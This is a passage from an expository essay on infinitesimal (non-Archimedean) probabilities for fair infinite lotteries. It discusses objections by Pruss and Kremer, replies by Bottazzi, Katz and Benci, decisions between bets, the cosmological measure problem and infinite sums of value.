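where st stands for the standard part. The new function keeps the real part of every probability and multiplies the infinitesimal part by c. With c = 2, each ticket's chance rises from 1/α to 2/α and the chance of all tickets but one falls from 1 − 1/α to 1 − 2/α. The whole lottery keeps probability 1, which has no infinitesimal part to stretch.

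P′ is still finitely additive, because taking the standard part respects addition. It also ranks sets exactly as P does. Suppose P(B) exceeds P(A) by d. If d is infinitesimal, the new difference is c × d, which is still positive. If d is not infinitesimal, its standard part is a positive real number, and no change to the infinitesimal part can outweigh it. Pruss shows that P′ also agrees with P on every comparison between sums of probabilities with real-number weights, so it supports the same decisions when payoffs are real numbers. P′ also respects every symmetry that P respects.

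NAP's infinite additivity axiom rules out P′ if we keep the same ultrafilter. The axiom requires the probability of an event A to be the limit of the probabilities of A given finite sets of tickets. P′ agrees with P on all of these conditional probabilities, since the factor c cancels. Their limit is therefore P(A), so P′ fails the axiom wherever it differs from P.

If we count the tickets in their usual order, no other free ultrafilter produces P′ either. There are about √n perfect squares among the first n tickets, so the probability of drawing a square is about 1/√α. If we square that probability and divide by the probability of drawing any single ticket, the result is infinitely close to 1, whichever free ultrafilter we use. For P′, the same calculation gives a result infinitely close to c.

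Rescaling also breaks independence, as Pruss acknowledges it may. In two independent draws, the chance that ticket 1 wins both is 1/α². Rescaling turns this into c/α², but the product of the two rescaled chances is c²/α².

*Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (Bottazzi and Katz 2020) sets out a second theorem by Pruss, for functions that satisfy NAP's infinite additivity. The theorem uses an automorphism, a rearrangement of the hyperreal numbers that preserves addition and multiplication. The automorphism used here moves every number except the reals. Applying it to all the values of P gives a function that still satisfies infinite additivity. It also preserves independence, because it preserves products. Suitable fields have uncountably many such automorphisms.

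This result is harder to block but less worrying. The rearranged function comes from the same ultrafilter as P, because the rearrangement leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and so doesn't affect which collections count. It changes only which hyperreal number represents each sequence of fractions. A defender can regard this as a change of notation, since every ratio and comparison has an exact counterpart. Kremer's result is more serious for NAP, because there the ultrafilter itself changes, and the probability of one set can move from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

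### Moving to a hyperfinite lottery

Bottazzi and Katz think Pruss's alternatives are illegitimate. Their argument depends on the distinction between internal and external objects in non-standard analysis. Internal sets and functions obey the transfer principle, which carries the ordinary first-order laws over to the hyperreals. The set {1, …, α}, which contains infinite whole numbers as well as the ordinary ones, is internal. It is also hyperfinite, meaning it is infinite but has the first-order properties of a finite set.

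In a fair lottery on {1, …, α}, each ticket has probability 1/α, and the chances of all α tickets add up to 1. After rescaling, they add up to c, although the whole set still has probability 1. Every internal probability function gives the whole set the sum of its tickets' chances, so the rescaled function is external. Bottazzi and Katz also prove that the identity is the only internal automorphism. A given hyperfinite sample space has exactly one internal probability function that treats all its tickets equally.

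Bottazzi and Katz acknowledge that NAP functions on the natural numbers are external too, but show that each is the restriction of an internal one. To find the probability of a set A of ordinary tickets, we extend A to the infinite numbers and take its share of the hyperfinite set. This answers Pruss's rescaling, but it does not remove Kremer's indeterminacy. If K is infinite, the set S has a probability close to 0 in a hyperfinite lottery with (2K)! tickets and close to 1 in one with (2K+1)! tickets. The uniqueness result holds only after we choose one of these lotteries.

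Wenmackers and Horsten had already considered the lottery on {1, …, α} and called it a solution to "a different problem". Its tickets are ordered quite differently from the natural numbers. The set of ordinary natural numbers is external, so the internal probability function gives it no probability, and we cannot recover the original lottery by conditioning on an ordinary number being drawn. Bottazzi and Katz would answer that a physical process does not come with one correct sample space, and that the natural numbers are also an idealisation. That answer is plausible for a spinning pointer or a long run of coin tosses, but less convincing when the lottery is defined to have one ticket for each natural number.

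The two settings also differ with respect to an argument Pruss published in 2014 that infinitesimals are too small to be the chances of single tickets. Suppose each ticket in the lottery on the natural numbers has chance ε. Choose an infinite whole number M much smaller than 1/ε and hold a fair lottery on {1, …, M}. Each of its tickets seems to have chance 1/M, which is greater than ε. But {1, …, M} contains all the natural numbers and more, so a ticket would have a better chance in the larger lottery.

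Benci and colleagues reply that this mixes two theories. The value 1/M comes from an internal theory, which assigns no probability to the set of natural numbers. NAP can also describe the lottery on {1, …, M} by building a second, larger number system, in which each ticket has a probability less than 1/α. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that defenders of infinitesimals disagree about a hyperfinite lottery, since Bottazzi and Katz regard 1/M as the uniquely correct value.

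Pruss also appeals to intuition by comparing the fair lottery with an unfair one in which ticket n has chance 1/2ⁿ. Every ticket in the unfair lottery is infinitely more likely to win than any ticket in the fair one, yet the unfair chances add up to only 1, so he asks how the infinitesimal chances could add up to as much. Benci and colleagues answer that the two totals come from different kinds of infinite sum, so comparing them ticket by ticket proves nothing. In NAP, the chances 1/2ⁿ add up to 1 − 1/2^α, which is infinitesimally less than 1.

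In *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), Bottazzi and Katz repeat their reply to the rescaling, but their main result concerns a fair spinner, a pointer that is equally likely to stop at any angle. They show that no selection of the commonly assumed hypotheses determines a unique model of the spinner, with or without infinitesimals. They don't think this is necessarily a drawback, because different models can capture different aspects of one process. If they are right, non-uniqueness is not specific to models with infinitesimals, though it remains a problem for anyone who wants a single answer.

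### What the whole family agrees on

Benci and colleagues see no reason to assume that an infinite lottery has a unique best model. Even if nature contained a correct ultrafilter, they say, finitely many experiments could never identify it. Easwaran had objected that infinitesimal probabilities add arbitrary structure, because they rank sets when nothing about the lottery determines a ranking. Following a suggestion by Hájek, Benci and colleagues reply that we can consider the whole family of NAP functions and trust only what is true in all of them. The spread of values across the family then shows how much the description of the lottery leaves open.

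How much this tells us depends on which ultrafilters we admit. Suppose we admit every one that NAP allows. Let A and B be two sets that each have infinitely many members outside the other, such as the evens and the odds. Some NAP function then ranks A above B, and another ranks B above A:

1. Take any finite set of tickets. By adding enough tickets that belong to A but not to B, we get a larger finite set that contains more members of A than of B.
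2. The condition "λ has more members of A than of B" is therefore compatible with requiring λ to contain any finite selection of tickets.
3. Conditions that are compatible in this way can all count under one ultrafilter. That ultrafilter satisfies NAP's requirements and makes A more probable than B.
4. Adding tickets that belong to B but not to A gives the opposite ranking.

By adding tickets in the right proportions, we can also give any infinite set with an infinite complement a probability with any standard part from 0 to 1. The evens, the multiples of 100 and the set S therefore all have the same range. Norton gives all such sets the same chance, and the full family comes close to this by giving them all the same range.

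All NAP functions still agree on some comparisons. If B has only m members outside A, and A has more than m outside B, they all make A more probable. So a set is always more probable than any of its proper subsets. These shared comparisons are close to Parker's comparative logic, which also leaves the evens and the odds unranked. Easwaran could accept them without using infinitesimals, since he thinks we can consider whether one set is part of another separately from their probabilities.

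If we admit only ultrafilters that contain the collection of sets {1, …, n}, they agree on much more. They all put the probability of the evens within an infinitesimal of 1/2 and that of the multiples of 4 within an infinitesimal of 1/4. The numbers with an even number of binary digits have a probability between about 1/3 and 2/3, so every ultrafilter in this family ranks them above the multiples of 4. For a lottery whose tickets really come in this order, the family is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because it gives definite values where the order supports them and a range elsewhere.

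For tickets without an order, no other way of narrowing the family avoids the difficulty. Suppose we impose a condition that treats all numberings alike, so that relabelling a member of the family always gives another member. Some relabelling turns A into B and B into A by swapping the tickets that belong only to A with those that belong only to B and leaving the rest alone. If one member of the family ranks A above B, its relabelled counterpart ranks B above A. For every member to rank one of two such sets above the other, we must therefore favour some numberings over others when we choose the family.

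## What the dependence does to choices between bets

Infinitesimal probabilities give a gambler a reason to prefer one ticket to none, and two tickets to one. In NAP a ticket for a prize of 1,000,000 is worth 1,000,000/α instead of nothing, and two tickets are worth 2,000,000/α. Both values are smaller than a cent, so a ticket is never worth buying for a cent. If the prizes have an upper limit, infinitesimals only break ties between offers with the same real-valued expectation.

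### Breaking ties without infinitesimals

Easwaran argues in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014) that real-valued probabilities are enough if we also consider which events contain others. On his proposal, A is more likely than B if A has the higher probability or if B is a proper part of A. A win for ticket 1 or 2 is therefore more likely than a win for ticket 1, although both events have probability zero.

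This helps Easwaran answer an argument for regularity from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If ticket 7 has probability zero, a bet on it has a fair price of zero. Someone who accepts that price should be willing to give the bet away, and can then lose money but never gain any. Easwaran replies that expected value only determines what to do when the price is above or below the fair one. At exactly the fair price, we can decide on other grounds, and a possible loss with no possible gain is a good reason to refuse.

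Set inclusion doesn't rank ticket 1 against tickets 2 and 3, because neither set contains the other. Easwaran's other proposal is to compare the probabilities of the two events given that at least one of them happens, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. But if we add all the multiples of 4 to both sets, both conditional probabilities become 1, so this comparison doesn't rank them either.

*Standard Decision Theory Corrected* (Vallentyne 2000) gives a principle that covers this case. If one option is better than another in a lottery restricted to some finite set of tickets, and stays better however many more tickets we add, then it is better in the infinite lottery too. So a bet on tickets 2 and 3 plus the multiples of 4 is better than a bet on ticket 1 plus the multiples of 4, because it has at least one more winning ticket in every finite lottery that includes 2 and 3.

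Vallentyne weakens the principle to deal with a lottery where ticket 1 pays 1, ticket 2 pays 1/2, ticket 3 pays 1/4 and so on. In every finite lottery that includes ticket 1, that ticket is worth more than all the others together. But 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, so Vallentyne thinks ticket 1 and the rest are equally valuable in the infinite lottery. The weakened principle requires a lead of at least k/n in a lottery with n tickets, for some fixed positive number k. But every NAP function makes ticket 1 worth slightly more than the rest, because NAP's infinite sum of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … falls infinitesimally short of 1.

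### Three bets

Suppose two people bet on the same lottery. One counts the tickets in their usual order, and the other counts them in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 9, 4, …, which gives the even tickets a probability of about 1/3. The numbers printed on the tickets are the same for both people.

The first bet pays 3 if the winning number is even and costs 2 if it is odd. Ignoring infinitesimals, its expected value is

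- in the usual order, 3 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/2;
- along the list, 3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3.

The first person should accept the bet and the second should refuse it. Neither is close to indifferent, since the first would pay up to 1/2 to take the bet and the second would pay up to 1/3 to avoid it. Asymptotic density gives the same two values, so the disagreement doesn't come from using infinitesimals.

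The second bet offers a prize of 1 on either the odds or the evens, with the tickets in their usual order. If the even positions count under the ultrafilter, the two offers are worth the same. If the odd positions count, the difference is

(1/2 + 1/(2α)) − (1/2 − 1/(2α)) = 1/α.

Betting on the odd numbers is then better by the value of a single ticket. That value is infinitesimal even if the prize is a million, so a one-cent fee for betting on the odd numbers would outweigh the advantage.

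In the third bet, ticket n pays n. The average prize among the first n tickets in the usual order is (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2. The expected prize is therefore (α + 1)/2, as Wenmackers (2023) calculates in *Uniform probability in cosmology*. The first six tickets on the list pay 1 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 9 + 4 = 24, an average of 4. The average prize among the first n tickets on the list is exactly 2n/3 when n is a multiple of 6, and within 1 of 2n/3 otherwise.

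| Tickets counted | Average prize, usual order | Average prize, along the list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 600 | 300.5 | 400 |
| α | (α + 1)/2 | about 2α/3 |

Both expected values are infinite, so both people would pay any finite price to play. Benci and colleagues warn against comparisons such as saying that counting along the list makes the bet worth α/6 more. NAP builds its number system from the sample space and an ultrafilter, so values from two models need not belong to the same system. To compare two values, we need one model that covers both.

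We can respect this warning and still get conflicting advice. Suppose the gambler can choose between two prizes: the number on the winning ticket, or that ticket's place on the list. Ticket 5 is in third place, for example, so it pays either 5 or 3. If we count the tickets in their usual order, a quarter of them (1, 5, 9, …) have places about half as large as their numbers, and the rest have places about one and a half times as large. On average, the place is worth 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 3/2 = 5/4 times as much as the number.

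| Prize | Usual order | Along the list |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the ticket | about α/2 | about 2α/3 |
| Place on the list | about 5α/8 | about α/2 |

Someone who counts in the usual order should choose the place, while someone who counts along the list should choose the number, even though each of them compares two values within a single model.

### Trusting only what every function agrees on

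Benci and colleagues use the whole family of NAP functions to assess such choices. In the second bet, they say, one may reasonably favour the odds, because some functions make the odds more probable and none makes the evens more probable. Real-valued probabilities give no reason to choose either set, and Easwaran's appeal to set inclusion doesn't help, because the sets do not overlap.

This preference for the odd tickets depends on a family that counts the tickets in their usual order, and swapping neighbours is enough to reverse it. If we count them as 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, the number of evens counted is never behind the number of odds, and the rule favours the evens instead. For tickets without a real order, it seems better to leave the two bets unranked, as Easwaran does.

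The family is more useful when the probabilities differ by more than an infinitesimal. Benci and colleagues imagine a choice between betting on the multiples of 4 and betting on a set such as the numbers with an even number of binary digits, whose probability lies between about 1/3 and 2/3. If the prize is 12, the bet on the multiples of 4 is worth about 3 and the other bet is worth between about 4 and 8, so we can choose the other bet without knowing its exact value. But the real-valued extensions of asymptotic density would support the same choice.

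The rule does not rank two bets when the functions disagree about which is better. A bet that pays 12 if the winning number is even is worth about 6, which lies inside the range from 4 to 8, so the family does not rank it against the bet on binary digits. Now suppose one bet pays 3 if the winning number has an even number of binary digits and costs 2 otherwise, and a second bet has these outcomes reversed. Each is worth between about −1/3 and 4/3, so the family does not settle whether to accept or refuse it. Together, the two bets pay 1 whichever ticket wins, but a gambler offered them one at a time could refuse both without breaking the rule, and so miss a certain gain.

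Families of ordinary probability functions, which philosophers use to represent imprecise probabilities, lead to the same difficulty. Easwaran mentions an argument by Adam Elga that no reasonable decision theory exists for imprecise probabilities. Easwaran thinks any good reply will have to use more than a single expected value.

If the tickets have no order and we admit every NAP function, the first bet can be worth anything from about −2 to about 3, depending on the function, and the family of functions no longer ranks the odd-numbered tickets higher in the second bet. It still ranks only the sets that Vallentyne's principle also ranks.

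Vallentyne thinks it is right to say nothing about other pairs of infinite sets, such as the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 19. Suppose a ball rolls along an infinite line divided into equal, numbered intervals, and is equally likely to stop in any of them. Which set is more likely depends on how the numbers are arranged, and someone who knows only that the numbers are equally likely doesn't know the arrangement. But neither Vallentyne's principle nor the full family helps a gambler who must choose between the two sets.

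### Universes without a numbering

Cosmologists face the same difficulty with the pocket universes of eternal inflation, Norton's example of a collection without a preferred order. Inflation is a brief period of very rapid expansion that many cosmologists think occurred in the early universe. In eternal inflation, this expansion ends only in patches. Each patch becomes a pocket universe, while the space outside keeps expanding and produces more of them without end. The measure problem is to determine how probable it is that a pocket universe has some property, such as being like ours. If universes like ours were exceptional, that would count against the theory.

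*Infinite Lottery Machines* quotes a passage in which Alan Guth, who introduced inflation into cosmology, illustrates the difficulty by ordering the whole numbers so that 2/3 of them appear to be odd. Paul Steinhardt, who also helped found the theory but now criticizes it, imagines a sack with infinitely many quarters and pennies. We can sort them into piles with one quarter for every penny, or with ten quarters for every penny, and neither method is the right one. Steinhardt concludes that a theory that needs an extra rule for weighting universes predicts nothing on its own.

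Norton agrees that no way of sorting the coins is the right one, but denies that a theory without probabilities has failed. In his logic, "like ours" and "unlike ours" have the same chance whenever there are infinitely many universes of each kind, so we can't use it to decide whether to expect a universe like ours. Norton accepts this result because he thinks there is no guarantee that we can have theories that make the predictions we want.

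Parker claims that his finer comparative logic gives better advice than Norton's about choosing between sets of tickets, but he finds it no more useful for evaluating theories of many universes. The universes like ours and those unlike ours form two infinite sets with no members in common, and Parker knows of no well-motivated way to compare such sets.

Wenmackers thinks it is too early to give up on probabilities. If we know only that a finite lottery is fair, we can't calculate a ticket's chance either, because we don't know how many tickets there are, and that is a reason to look for more information. Wenmackers also proposes that whoever assigns the numbers must not "peek" at the property whose probability we want. Both ways of sorting the coins break this rule, since we have to see whether a coin is a quarter before we know where to put it. Drawing the coins blindly, one after another,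 would follow it.

The test rules out contrived orders, but it doesn't give a probability. Each blind draw from the sack is a fair infinite lottery, so we would need to know the chance of a quarter already to say what sequence to expect. If someone printed the numbers on the lottery tickets arbitrarily, the test doesn't favour the usual order either, because sorting the tickets by number also reveals which are even.

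Guth points out that the order in which the pocket universes form, a seemingly natural choice, depends on the observer. Some observers will see one universe form first while others see the opposite, because no signal can pass between the two events. Wenmackers suggests looking at the range of values that all such time orders allow, much as Benci and colleagues do with ultrafilters. This still assumes that time is the right thing to count by. Physicists have tried many other cut-offs, and these give different results.

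Wenmackers also describes a disagreement about how probable inflation is among the possible histories of a universe. The standard way of measuring these histories gives an infinite total, so someone must choose how to take a limit, as in the lottery, even though the histories do not form a list like the tickets. Gibbons and Turok treated as the same all universes that no observation could distinguish from a perfectly flat one, and found that inflation is exponentially unlikely in simple models. Carroll and Tam started from the same measure but kept those universes, and concluded that nearly all universes are almost flat.

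### Adding up value over infinitely many people

Infinite sums also matter when we ask how good a world with infinitely many people is. An ordinary infinite series often has no finite total, whereas NAP's sum assigns a number to every infinite collection of real values. Benci and colleagues point to a theory of utility by Marcus Pivato that closely resembles NAP in its construction and allows infinite and infinitesimal values. The attraction, as with lottery tickets, is that a single improvement raises the total. If everyone's life has a value of 1, the total is α, and improving one life by 1 raises it to α + 1.

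Benci and colleagues note that their sum depends on the ultrafilter, and the effect can be larger than it was for the bets. Suppose lives have the values 1, −1, 1, −1, … in some order. The running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the sum is 1 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions and 0 if it contains the set of even positions. In the second bet, the same choice made a difference of only 1/α, because a probability is a count divided by α. The sum of the values isn't divided by α, so the ultrafilter alone determines whether this world is better than one with nobody in it.

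The order of counting can even change whether the same people with the same lives make the world infinitely good or infinitely bad. If we number the people and give every even-numbered life a value of 3 and every odd-numbered life a value of −2, the first n people in the usual order have a total value of about n/2, so the sum is about α/2. Along the list 1, 2, 5, 3, 9, 4, …, the sum is about −α/3.

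If a policy affects only finitely many people, it changes the total by the same amount under every ultrafilter and in every order of counting. For example, if one person gains 5 and another loses 3, the total rises by 2. But if a policy helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others, whether it raises the total can depend on the order in which we count them.
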